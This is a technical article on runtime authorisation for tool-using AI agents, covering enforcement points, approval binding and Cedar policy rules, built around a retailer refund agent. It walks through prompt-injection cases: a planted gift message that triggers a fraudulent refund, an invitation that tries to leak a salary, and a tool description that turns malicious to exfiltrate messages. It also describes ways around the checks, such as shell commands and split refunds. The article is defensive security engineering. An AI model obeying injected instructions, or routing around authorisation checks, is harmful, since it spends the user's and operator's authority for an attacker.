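# Runtime authorisation of AI agent tool calls and how it works with adversarial testing before deployment

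## Why an agent's tool calls need a separate permission check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which are ordinary software functions that look up an order, read a file, send an email or pay out money. Runtime authorisation means deciding whether to permit each tool call before it runs. Software outside the model makes this decision, so it does not depend on whether the model understood its instructions or was tricked. Developers can pair this with adversarial testing, in which people attack the agent before release to see what they can make it do. Much of the reasoning behind both practices comes from the computer security of the 1970s and 1980s, when it was applied to compilers and file systems.

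### The agent loop

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. When a tool looks useful, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The surrounding software, often called the host, reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

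Suppose a retailer's customer support agent has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund for a given order and amount. The retailer wants the agent to refund at most 500 dollars, and only on orders from the last 90 days. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model calls the look-up tool, and the host returns a record of a 60-dollar order placed twelve days ago. The model then proposes a 60-dollar refund, and the host passes the request to the payment system, which pays it. Nothing in this loop checks the refund against the retailer's policy, so if the model had proposed 6,000 dollars, the host would have passed that on too.

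Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 that gives agents a common way to discover and call tools. The project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though downloads are a loose guide to how many agents are in service. The supply of tools has also grown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on something rather than only read it.

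The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents send tool calls but mostly leaves open who may make them. Microsoft, introducing a product meant to fill this gap, points out that the protocol has no built-in step that checks whether a particular agent may use a particular tool with particular arguments. The MCP specification does require tool servers to "implement proper access controls", but whoever writes the server decides what counts as proper. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many implementations omit authentication entirely, and those that have it often do not distinguish between permission to read and permission to delete.

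### A valid credential is not permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, illustrates the difference with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. Both are employees with valid logins, but the system should still refuse to give the reservation agent the list.

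An AI agent usually acts with a credential that its host holds, often a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a user or company grant a program limited access to a service. Short labels called scopes, such as "email.send", define that access. Surapani and colleagues observe that such a scope doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task for which the user wanted an email sent. Similarly, a token with a scope for issuing refunds is as valid for 6,000 dollars as for 60, so a payment system that checks only whether the token is authentic, unexpired and correctly scoped will allow both refunds.

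The NSA guidance gives an example from real software, the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users granted the server blanket access to act for them in both their private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish what it found in a public one. The grant covered both reading and writing, but users had never agreed to combining them to make private content public.

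Finer scopes still require runtime authorisation if they depend on a tool call's arguments. The authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which are optional for implementers, allow a server to determine the scopes it requires from the arguments of a request. A payment server could therefore require a special scope for refunds above 500 dollars, but it would have to read the arguments of each call and apply that rule before the call runs.

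Three of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder apply directly to agents. One is *least privilege*, the principle that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job needs. A support agent does not need a tool that changes prices, so the retailer should not connect one. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, but it is not enough on its own, because the agent does need the refund tool, which is the dangerous one.

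*Complete mediation* goes further: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle also calls for caution about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. A token issued at the start of a session is a remembered result, recording a decision made before anyone knew what the agent would ask for.

Under *fail-safe defaults*, now more often called default deny, the system refuses any request that no rule permits. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If the retailer forgets to permit a legitimate action, a customer complains and somebody fixes the rule. If the retailer lists forbidden actions instead and omits one, the agent can take that action for months before anybody notices.

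### The confused deputy

These principles matter partly because a program with legitimate authority can't be relied on to use it only for legitimate purposes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, describing how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, which it stored in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write files anywhere in that directory. The billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler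 held the licence. The compiler then overwrote the billing data.

Hardy locates the fault in the compiler's having "authority stemming from two sources", not in a stolen password or an error in the code that wrote the debugging output. The compiler had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Making it refuse to write to SYSX would have blocked users who had a right to put files there, and giving it a list of sensitive files would have meant revising the compiler whenever the list grew. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing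 file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

The support agent is a deputy in the same position. It carries out customers' requests with the retailer's authority over the payment system. It also reads text from third parties, which allows *indirect prompt injection*, where instructions meant to redirect the agent are hidden in content it reads, such as an email or a document.

Suppose the retailer's order records include gift messages. A fraudster sends a stranger a cheap present with a message stating that support staff must refund 4,800 dollars on order 7731, which is the fraudster's own. When the stranger asks the agent where the parcel is, the agent looks up the order, and the gift message enters the model's input alongside the retailer's instructions and the stranger's question. The model may well propose the refund. If it does, the payment system receives a valid credential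 and pays. A check on the amount would block this call, but not one for 480 dollars. To block that, the retailer needs a further rule that the order must belong to the customer in the chat, and some injected calls satisfy every rule of that sort.

Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection this way, as a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. They note that a tool is both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of unvetted text. In one respect, the agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. Programmers could in principle rewrite the compiler so that it always specified which authority it was using. A model can also state on whose behalf it is acting, but that statement is generated by the same process that the injected message may have steered, so the mechanism that keeps the authorities separate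 has to be outside the model.

### Instructions in the prompt, and how to test them

The easiest alternative to a separate check is to write the policy into the model's instructions, for example by telling it never to refund more than 500 dollars and to ignore any commands found in customer data. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, calls this insufficient because adversarial phrasing or prompt injection can manipulate a prompt. AWS sells a product that checks tool calls outside the prompt, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, and the claim is worth testing.

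Adversarial testing consists of deliberate attempts, before deployment, to make the agent do what it should not. Testers might pose as a customer with a sad story and a 95-day-old receipt, or plant messages in order records, and then watch which calls the model proposes. They can do this harmlessly by running the agent against a dummy payment system. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The practice has a long history. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose computer systems had, in every case, found a way to get unauthorised information. They also explained that a clean result would be limited evidence of security, because it is hard to show that the testers thought of every threat.

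Microsoft ran a small test of this kind, with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, on an agent whose only safeguard was written safety instructions. It reported a violation rate of 26.67%. Its wording suggests that this percentage covers only the adversarial prompts, which would mean 12 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Because the sample is tiny and the result appeared in a post launching Microsoft's own enforcement software, the rate is not a reliable estimate for other agents. A better model might have a much lower rate, but an attacker who fails can usually try again with different wording, so even a 1% failure rate gives little protection against someone with unlimited tries. A rule that compares the amount with 500 gives the same result however persuasive the customer is.

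### Enforcement and decision

Systems that check requests externally usually split the work between two components. The *policy enforcement point* intercepts a call, and the *policy decision point* evaluates the rules for that call and returns a decision. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the call accordingly.

The terms "enforcement point" and "decision point" were in use in access management long before there were AI agents to control. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), a specification from an industry standards body, defines a language for access rules and includes a diagram of how requests flow. The enforcement point receives a request and the decision point evaluates it using facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances, then returns its answer to the enforcement point. People write and manage the rules at a third component,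 the policy administration point. OASIS ratified version 1.0 in February 2003, according to TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*, and its draft of version 4.0 still uses both terms.

Cloud providers have applied this arrangement to agents. In the design AWS recommends, a gateway between the agent and its tools is the enforcement point, and a separate engine evaluates rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source authorisation language. Microsoft's toolkit likewise sits between the agent's MCP client and the tool servers.

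The enforcement point and the decision point are separate because they have different requirements. The enforcement point must be on every path from the agent to the payment system. If the agent can go around it, mediation is incomplete and even good rules can be bypassed. The decision point has to be correct, which is easier when it is small. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use does not reveal an unwanted path through them. Keeping the rules separate also lets the retailer raise its limit from 500 dollars to 600 by editing one rule, without changing the agent, its prompt or the payment system.

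### What the check trusts

The central assumption in the threat model for runtime authorisation is that the AI model is untrusted. Surapani and colleagues call models "unreliable authorization subjects", though they do not suppose that models are malicious, and say designers should treat a model's output as an input to the authorisation decision. In practice, this means building the check as though an attacker had written the tool call, because after a successful prompt injection an attacker has effectively written it.

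The attacker might be a customer who asks for more than the policy allows, an outsider who plants text where the agent will read it, or the supplier of a tool. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server's tool description steered the agent into exposing the messages. The description was harmless at installation and changed only after the second use, so an initial review would have found nothing wrong.

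The trusted components are the enforcement software, including the decision point and its rules, and the identity system that establishes which customer has logged in. "Trusted" here means that the defence depends on them, even though they may not be secure. An attacker who can forge a login or take over the gateway gets past every rule. Relying on the identity system also means that the customer's identity must reach the decision point from the login session, never from an argument the model wrote. Otherwise, an injected message could make the model name any customer the attacker chose.

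Surapani and colleagues mostly exclude tampering with the model's weights or training from their scope. Treating the model as untrusted still covers part of that risk, because the check refuses a 6,000-dollar refund whether the model proposing it was sabotaged or deceived. A check on tool calls doesn't cover what the model writes to the customer. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, governs an agent's actions but not its messages. If a support agent promises a customer 6,000 dollars in chat, it makes no tool call, so the enforcement point has nothing to intercept.

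## The path of one call from proposal to decision

In the kettle example, the model has looked up the order and now proposes a refund. The proposed call is to the function "issue_refund", with four arguments: order 5518, an amount of 60, the currency USD and the reason code "damaged". Before any money moves, the retailer's software has to intercept this call, turn it into a request for the decision point, look up the facts the rules depend on, evaluate the rules and act on the result.

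The model wrote all four arguments, so an attacker who has misled the model can choose them. Rules can still rely on some of them. The payment system will pay exactly the amount in the call, so a rule that compares this amount with 500 checks what will be paid. But the reason code is only a claim, and the model can write "damaged" whether or not anything is broken. To check such claims, the rules need a source that the model can't write to, such as the login session or the order database.

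### Intercepting the call and describing it

The host runs the tools, so it is the natural place to interrupt a call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, an open specification that does this with a hook, a function that the agent framework runs at a fixed point in its loop. This hook runs just before every tool call, and the framework waits for its result before continuing.

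The enforcement point then has to put the call into a standard form. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime for agents on a user's own machine that gives each proposal an identifier, decodes its arguments and matches it to a known tool. Malformed proposals go back to the model as errors and never reach the permission check. Decoding matters for security because the check and the tool must read the same values. Otherwise, the check could read a refund of "60,00" as sixty and approve it, and the payment system could then pay out six thousand.

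A request to the decision point needs to identify who is acting, what they want to do, the target of the action and the circumstances. The AuthZEN Authorization API, a standard format for these requests, calls them the subject, action, resource and context. According to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* list of specifications, the format lets enforcement and decision points communicate regardless of how each works internally, so a retailer could replace its rule engine without rebuilding its gateway. The foundation, a standards body for digital identity, approved version 1.0 as a final specification in January 2026. Jordan (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, recorded 81 votes in favour, one against and 25 abstentions.

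The API does not specify how to turn a tool call into those four parts. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two specifications for doing this, one general and one for MCP. Both were still drafts in July 2026. In the paper's example, an agent calls a tool named "get_customer" on behalf of a user, Alice. The mapping takes the subject from Alice's access token, the action from the tool's name and the resource from the customer number in the arguments. The context contains the agent's identity from the token and a case number from the arguments.

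The model therefore writes both the customer number and the case number. It has to write the customer number to specify which record to open, and this does no harm if a rule checks the number against a trusted list of the customers Alice may view. But a rule that opened the record just because the call included a case number would give no protection, because the model could invent one.

For the kettle refund, the finished request might contain the following.

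| Value | Source | Can the model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer C-204 | Login session | No |
| Identity of the support agent | The host's own credential | No |
| Action "issue_refund" | Tool name in the call | Yes, among the connected tools |
| Order 5518 | Argument | Yes |
| 60, USD, "damaged" | Arguments | Yes |
| Order's owner, date and price | Order database | Only by naming another order |
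| Current time | Server clock | No |

### Facts the call does not contain

The retailer's rules require that the order belong to the customer in the chat and be no more than 90 days old. The enforcement software has to look up the order's owner and date in the order database, using the order number in the call. If the refund tool took these as arguments instead, a misled model could enter a false owner or date, although this design would be easier because the model has just read both. Surapani and colleagues warn against basing a decision on attributes from the same model the rules are supposed to govern.

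Jin and colleagues describe an agent that answers support tickets and may send a reply without human review only if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. They use the rule to illustrate separating the model's judgement from the host's authorisation. But the model supplies the confidence value itself, so an injected message only has to get it to write 0.95. A score from separate software would be harder to fake, and a rule about who may receive the reply would not need a score.

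*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. The agent supplies the intended action and its context, while controlled systems such as ticketing software supply identity and evidence. Each rule requires a specific type of evidence, and only an accepted item of that type satisfies it. If the retailer required a warehouse receipt for returned goods, ten emails from the customer describing the return would not satisfy the rule.

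### The Open Agent Passport, line by line

The passport is a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities, such as fetching web pages or charging a card, and its limits, such as the largest transaction it may make. Separate files called policy packs contain the rules for each kind of action. The published pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. Each of its three rules pairs a condition with a code to return if the condition is true. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, the company that operates the reference implementation, so the account of its properties comes from its developer.

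The decision algorithm takes the tool call, the passport and the policy packs as input. It stops at the first test that determines the result and signs a log entry whatever that result is.

- **Lines 1 and 2** refuse the call if the passport is not active, for example because someone has suspended it.
- **Lines 3 and 4** refuse it if the passport does not list the capability that the call needs.
- **Lines 5 to 7** look up the policy pack for that capability and refuse the call if there is none.
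- **Lines 8 and 9** compare the passport's assurance level with the pack's minimum. These levels grade how thoroughly someone has verified the passport, from self-declaration up to checks on financial records. The refund pack requires the third of six levels, verification through GitHub.
- **Lines 10 to 12** go through the pack's rules and refuse the call at the first condition that is true, returning that rule's code.
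- **Lines 13 and 14** return "escalate", meaning that a person must decide, if the passport requires approval. The reference implementation does not yet include this step.
- **Line 15** allows the call.

If the passport sets a limit of $500, the kettle refund reaches line 15 and a $6,000 refund stops in the rule loop. This comparison is sound because the limit comes from the signed passport and the amount checked is the one the payment system will act on. The rule on reason codes is weaker because it checks only that the code is on an approved list, and a misled model can pick an approved code.

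The refund that the fraudster's gift message demanded, now for 480 dollars on order 7731, also reaches line 15. No rule in the published pack checks who owns the order or how old it is. The retailer could add rules for both, but the rule language can only compare values and test set membership, and it cannot access outside data. The enforcement software would therefore have to look up the owner and age first and put them in the request.

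This example also shows that the algorithm applies default deny only to capabilities. It refuses a call if the capability is missing from the passport, but it allows a call to a listed capability unless a condition rules it out. If a condition is forgotten, calls that it would have blocked can go ahead.

Uchibeke claims five properties for the procedure:

- *determinism*, so the same inputs always produce the same decision
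- *completeness*, so every valid input gets a decision
- *fail-closed* behaviour, so an invalid passport or missing policy leads to a refusal
- *non-bypassability*, so no call runs without an "allow"
- *auditability*, so every decision produces a signed entry

Of the five properties Uchibeke defines, only non-bypassability depends on the framework always invoking the hook, and Uchibeke accepts that it cannot be proved from the algorithm alone. The other four describe what the function does once it is invoked.

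Auditability and fail-closed behaviour have limits, though. A call that skips the hook leaves no signed entry, so the log covers every decision but not necessarily every action. If the decision service is unreachable, the algorithm never runs, so the hook itself has to refuse the call. Coverage may also differ between frameworks. In Uchibeke's list of integrations, the hook for the code editor Cursor is called "beforeShellExecution", which suggests that it may cover only shell commands.

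### The order of checks in Agentao

Agentao's algorithm can return allow, deny or prompt, where "prompt" means asking a person. It first runs built-in safety checks that refuse certain calls. If the session is in read-only mode, it then refuses any tool not marked as read-only. Next, it applies the host's prohibitions for this run. It then checks the host's general rules, followed by the rules for the current mode, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. If no rule matches, the algorithm prompts if the tool is flagged as requiring confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

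When the first matching rule decides a call, the order of the rules can change the decision. If the retailer writes a rule allowing all payment tools and, below it, a rule that sends refunds above 200 dollars to a person, the second rule never takes effect, because every refund matches the first. Jin and colleagues put the prohibitions for a run ahead of the general rules so that a broad permission can't override them. Rules in the Open Agent Passport can only refuse calls, so their order affects only which reason the agent receives.

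In the system described by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, rules can permit calls as well as refuse them, but their order has no effect. The system collects every rule that matches a call and refuses the call if any of them prohibits it. Otherwise, it sends the call to a person if any matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or if no rule matched. It allows all other calls. Adding a permission can therefore never cancel a prohibition, but the system needs people to staff the review queue.

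If a developer connects a new tool, writes no rule for it and leaves the confirmation flag off, the last branch of Jin and colleagues' algorithm lets Agentao run the tool in any mode whose own rules don't cover it. This fits poorly with their description of the procedure as conservative and their statement that unknown tools and ambiguous cases fail closed. The Open Agent Passport would refuse the same tool because the passport doesn't list it. The flag therefore matters a great deal, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions supplied with outside tools may be incomplete or manipulated. A host that uses Agentao would do better to set the flags itself, or to end its own rules with one that refuses everything else.

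### Tying an approval to one call

Suppose the retailer lets a supervisor approve refunds above 500 dollars, and a customer returns a 700-dollar oven. The supervisor needs to see more than the question "allow this action?". Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, the service, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. They also recommend letting the person edit the arguments or narrow the permission, as well as approve or refuse. They warn that too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically.

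The approval must then apply only to the call that the supervisor saw. If the software records that refunds are approved for the whole session, an injected message can trigger a refund she never saw. Agentao avoids this in the simple case by passing the same proposal to the confirmation screen and then to execution, with no new text from the model in between. For scheduled runs, when nobody is present to confirm calls, Jin and colleagues have the host decide in advance which tools are available.

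When approval takes hours, the software has to store the request and match the answer to it later. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a procedure for this, which the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted as a working group draft in June 2026. The decision point first returns an ordinary denial, with a note that someone may request approval before a certain time. The enforcement point submits the request to an approval service and receives a reference that it can keep through a restart while the supervisor decides. After she approves, the enforcement point queries the decision point again, and the refund runs only if the new answer is "allow". Without this second evaluation, the retailer might refund the oven twice if somebody else had already refunded it.

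McGuinness requires proof that the approval request matches the original denial, either through a token that nobody can alter undetected or through an identifier that the approval service can look up. The subject, action and resource must always match, but context values must match only if the decision point has declared them relevant to the decision.

That detail could cost the retailer money. If its mapping puts the order number in the resource and the amount in the context, and nobody declares the amount relevant, an approval of 700 dollars for the oven would also match a request for 6,000 dollars on the same order. The retailer can prevent this by declaring the amount relevant or by making it part of the resource or action. It can also store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the exact call, with the approval and check the call against it just before execution. If the supervisor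 edits the amount, the edited call counts as a new one and needs its own evaluation.

### Refusals the agent can work with

When a call is refused, the host still has to send the model a response. Jin and colleagues note that some model interfaces require a result for every tool call, even those that never ran. There is a good case for including the reason for the refusal rather than returning only an error.

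In a demonstration on HackerNoon that uses OpenClaw, an open agent framework, and a Cedar-based decision point, the agent keeps running after a refusal. It receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what would be permitted, and it can then choose a safer action, ask for clarification, seek approval or give up. Uchibeke's design similarly returns a code and a readable explanation. If the support agent learns that an oven refund exceeds its limit, it can tell the customer that a supervisor has to approve the refund. If it received only an error, it might retry the same call several times or tell the customer that the payment system is down.

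Giving the agent a reason for a refusal can also help an attacker. An agent following an injected message may learn that a refund of 700 dollars is over the limit and then propose one of 499 dollars, or two of 350. Agentao's refusal messages include an instruction not to attempt the denied action by other means. This is sensible, but the instruction is part of a prompt, so an injected message can contradict it.

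Explaining a refusal to the agent sacrifices little security if the rules are good, because every new attempt goes through the same check and a prohibited refund stays prohibited. If the rules have gaps, however, a detailed reason makes them easier to find. A retailer could return a general code such as "limit exceeded" to the agent and keep the full rule in its own log. It is still unclear how much replanning helps with legitimate tasks. The HackerNoon demonstration uses deliberately simple policies and gives no completion rates, and Jin and colleagues report no quantitative evaluation.

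### Execution and the record

If the decision is "allow", the enforcement point passes the call on with exactly the arguments it checked. It can also add the payment credential itself, so that the model never has it. The payment system pays 60 dollars and returns a confirmation, which becomes part of the model's next input and so gives injected text another way in. Agentao cleans up results before the model reads them, and Microsoft inspects responses from tool servers for hostile instructions. Either measure may miss something, but any call the model proposes next still has to pass the permission check.

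The audit record should let someone reconstruct what happened. An Open Agent Passport entry contains the agent, the tool, its arguments, the decision, the time and a signature. For every call that runs, Agentao records the decision, then the start of execution, then its end. An auditor can therefore distinguish a refund that the check blocked from one that it allowed but the payment system failed to complete. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also record which version of the rules applied, so if the retailer cuts its return period from 90 days to 60, an auditor can still test an earlier refund against the rules in force at the time.

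To make tampering visible, their system links the entries in a chain. Each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

*hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)*

Here *Rᵢ* is the current record, SHA256 is a standard hash function and the double bar joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old record changes every later hash. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out that an attacker with full control of the store could recompute the whole chain, so the retailer needs to keep a recent hash somewhere else or sign it with a key that the attacker doesn't have. An intact chain shows only that nobody has altered the records since the software wrote them, so it can't reveal a refund that bypassed the enforcement point.

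### Three places for the enforcement point

The retailer can put the check in the agent framework, in a network gateway or in the tool server that carries out the refund.

| Place | Information available | What goes around it | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the framework | Tool, arguments, session and often the conversation | A shell command or subprocess that contacts the payment service directly | The agent's calls run unchecked, with any credentials the host holds |
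| Network gateway | Tool, arguments and token, but usually not the conversation | A direct connection to the service, or a tool that runs locally | Every agent and service behind the gateway is exposed |
| Tool server | The operation and its own records, but often only the agent's identity | Direct access to the database or payment provider behind it | The attacker can issue refunds directly, but other services keep their own checks |

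Suppose the developers also gave the support agent a shell tool to resize customers' photographs. A misled model could use it to send a refund request straight to the payment service, with a token it found on the same machine. A hook on tool calls would intercept this as a request to run a command, not as a call to "issue_refund", so the refund rules would not apply. Writing rules that recognise every command capable of reaching the payment service is nearly impossible, because a command might start a script that contacts the service later. Uchibeke quotes guidance from NVIDIA that an application can no longer monitor what happens once it hands control to a subprocess.

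A gateway can close this route if the retailer's network blocks every other path to the payment service and only the gateway holds the credential. The shell command then has neither a connection nor a token. The gateway must still identify the requested tool correctly. Under MCP's July 2026 revision, it can read the tool's name from a message header, which is quicker than reading the whole message. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a post from the authorisation company Permit.io, advises checking that the header matches the body, because a caller could otherwise put "read_ticket" in the header and "issue_refund" in the body.

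A check in the tool server applies to calls from any agent, and the server may have access to the order records. But many tool servers are thin wrappers around another service, and anyone with a credential for that service can call it directly. The strongest place for the check is inside the payment service, because every refund has to go through it. However, the payment service usually receives only the agent's token, which doesn't identify the customer in the chat.

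Surapani and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with one attack. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary to an outside address. A check near the model can block the email but may have no record that the instruction came from the invitation. A wrapper around the email tool can read the recipient's address but can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an external address, so without further information it must allow all such messages or block them all. A check in the software that coordinates the agent's work has the full history, but it misses any call that bypasses that software.

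They conclude that deployments need several layers. For the retailer, this might mean a hook that supplies the customer's identity from the session, a gateway that applies the refund rules and holds the credential, and a fixed maximum in the payment service. If the hook fails, the gateway should refuse calls without a verified customer. If someone takes over the gateway, the maximum still limits each refund.

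### When the check cannot reach a decision

Sometimes the system can't reach a decision because the decision service is down, the order database doesn't respond, or the request lacks a field that a rule needs. A fail-closed system then refuses the call. This is the default in the Open Agent Passport, but an operator can let calls through during development or migration, and the log then records the override.

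When a system's rules list reasons to refuse, a missing value can let a call through by mistake. For example, a rule might refuse a refund when the order is more than 90 days old. If the database lookup fails and the software treats the missing age as zero, the condition is false and the refund goes through. The Open Agent Passport avoids this by refusing any request it can't fully evaluate and returning a code that marks an evaluation error. Agentao's hosts should take the same care with prohibiting rules, because a missing value may stop such a rule from matching and let a later rule allow the call.

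The drawback is that refunds stop whenever the check is down. Uchibeke's hosted service has a median response time of 53 milliseconds, but the hook still needs a time limit in case no answer comes, and after that the customer with the broken kettle has to wait. If the hook let calls through instead, an attacker could switch off every rule at once by overloading the decision service. A retailer can limit the disruption by holding stalled refunds in a queue for staff and letting the agent keep using low-risk tools, such as delivery tracking, under a small set of locally stored rules.

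## Writing rules for tool calls in Cedar

So far the retailer's limits of 500 dollars and 90 days are written only in English. The decision point needs them in a language that gives each rule one definite meaning. Cedar is a good one to learn from because its designers published its exact definition. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) give the grammar and the evaluation procedure in *Cedar*. Most of them worked at AWS, so their comparisons with rival languages deserve more caution than their definitions.

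### The parts of a rule

In Cedar, a 500-dollar limit can look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The first word is the rule's *effect*, either "permit" or "forbid". The brackets contain the *scope*, which restricts the rule to certain principals (whoever is acting), actions and resources. This scope restricts only the action, so the rule covers refunds by any principal on any resource. Optional conditions come last. A "when" condition must be true for the rule to apply, and an "unless" condition must be false. Conditions can use attributes of the principal and the resource, as well as the context, which can include the call's arguments.

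To evaluate a rule, the engine compares the request with the rule's scope and, if it matches, checks the conditions in order. The result is true, false or an error. According to Cedar's documentation, only conditions can cause an error, for example by referring to a value that the request lacks.

An "unless" clause on a forbid exempts requests from that forbid but does not permit them, though it is easy to misread it that way. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a forbid can never produce an allow. "Forbid refunds unless the order is under 90 days old" does not block refunds on newer orders, but the retailer still needs a separate permit to allow them.

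### From many rules to one decision

Cedar combines the results of all the rules with one formula. If *P* is the set of permits, *F* the set of forbids and *r* the request, then

*allow(r) ⟺ (∃ p ∈ P : p(r) = true) ∧ (∀ f ∈ F : f(r) ≠ true)*

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. It refuses all other requests, including those that no rule matches (default deny).

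The order of the rules doesn't affect the result of this formula. The engine evaluates each rule separately, and no rule can change a value that another rule uses. The engine then checks only whether any permit came out true and whether any forbid did. In Cedar, unlike in Agentao, the retailer's fraud team can keep its forbids in one file and the sales team its permits in another without agreeing on which file comes first. Adding a permit can only widen what the agent may do, and adding a forbid can only narrow it. An auditor who reads a forbid also knows that no permit added later can override it.

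The order of tests matters inside a condition. Cedar evaluates "A && B" from left to right and skips B if A is false. A condition can therefore test whether a field exists before using it, but reversing the two tests would raise an error on a request without the field.

Cedar has no loops and no stored state, so the engine evaluates a rule by working through a finite expression once. Neither a rule nor arguments chosen by a misled model can therefore keep the gateway running forever. Most operators take constant time, and those that search a set take time proportional to its size. Cutler and colleagues describe the running time as generally linear in the size of the rules and the input, and quadratic at worst, when a condition compares whole sets. A misled model could still slow the engine by sending a very long list, so a limit on the size of calls remains sensible.

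Because Cedar stores no state, it returns the same decision for the same request however often the agent makes it. Ten refunds of 499 dollars would each satisfy the permit, so limiting their total requires rules that take earlier calls into account.

The designers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language whose proof assistant checks mathematical proofs. They proved that the model always refuses a request when a forbid rule is true, and never allows one unless a permit rule is true. The proofs don't cover the engine that customers run, which is a separate program in Rust. To check that the engine matches the model, the designers test it extensively by giving both the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. This testing has found nearly two dozen bugs.

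Proofs about the engine don't show whether the retailer wrote the right rule. *Understanding Cedar policies*, for example, states a requirement as refunds of "$500 or less" but gives a rule with the condition "amount < 500", which blocks a refund of exactly $500. The support agent's limit is also "at most 500", so the retailer should write "<=" in the permit above.

### How a tool call becomes a Cedar request

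Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for checking agents' tool calls at a gateway. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy Overview* traces one tool call, a model's request to refund 450 on order 12345, through the service. The request arrives with a JSON Web Token, a set of statements about the caller (claims) signed by the login system.

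| Part of the Cedar request | Value in the example | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | User "user-123" | The token's subject claim |
| Tags on the principal | Username "refund-agent", role "admin", two scopes | The token's other claims |
| Action | "RefundTool__process_refund" | The tool name in the call |
| Resource | The refund gateway | The gateway's own identifier |
| Context | Order "12345", amount 450 | The arguments in the call |

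The principal is whoever the token identifies. In this example the username is "refund-agent", which looks like an account for the agent itself. Rules could then distinguish this agent from others, but not one customer from another. A rule about customers needs the customer's own token. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that a gateway using IAM, AWS's own identity system, gives the principal no tags, so its rules can't test claims.

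A rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows the difference between a claim and an argument. It permits bulk discounts for platinum-tier customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier is a claim in the signed token. Even if an injected message tells the model to promote a customer to platinum, it can't, because altering the claim would invalidate the signature. But the model writes the quantity and product types, which are arguments.

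AWS argues that tool-call arguments are safe to use because the rule confines them to permitted values. That holds for a refund amount, since the payment system pays exactly the amount the rule checked. It holds for the product types only if the discount tool discounts those types and nothing else. If the tool instead takes an order number and discounts everything in the order, a misled model can avoid the exception by leaving "limited_edition" off its list of product types.

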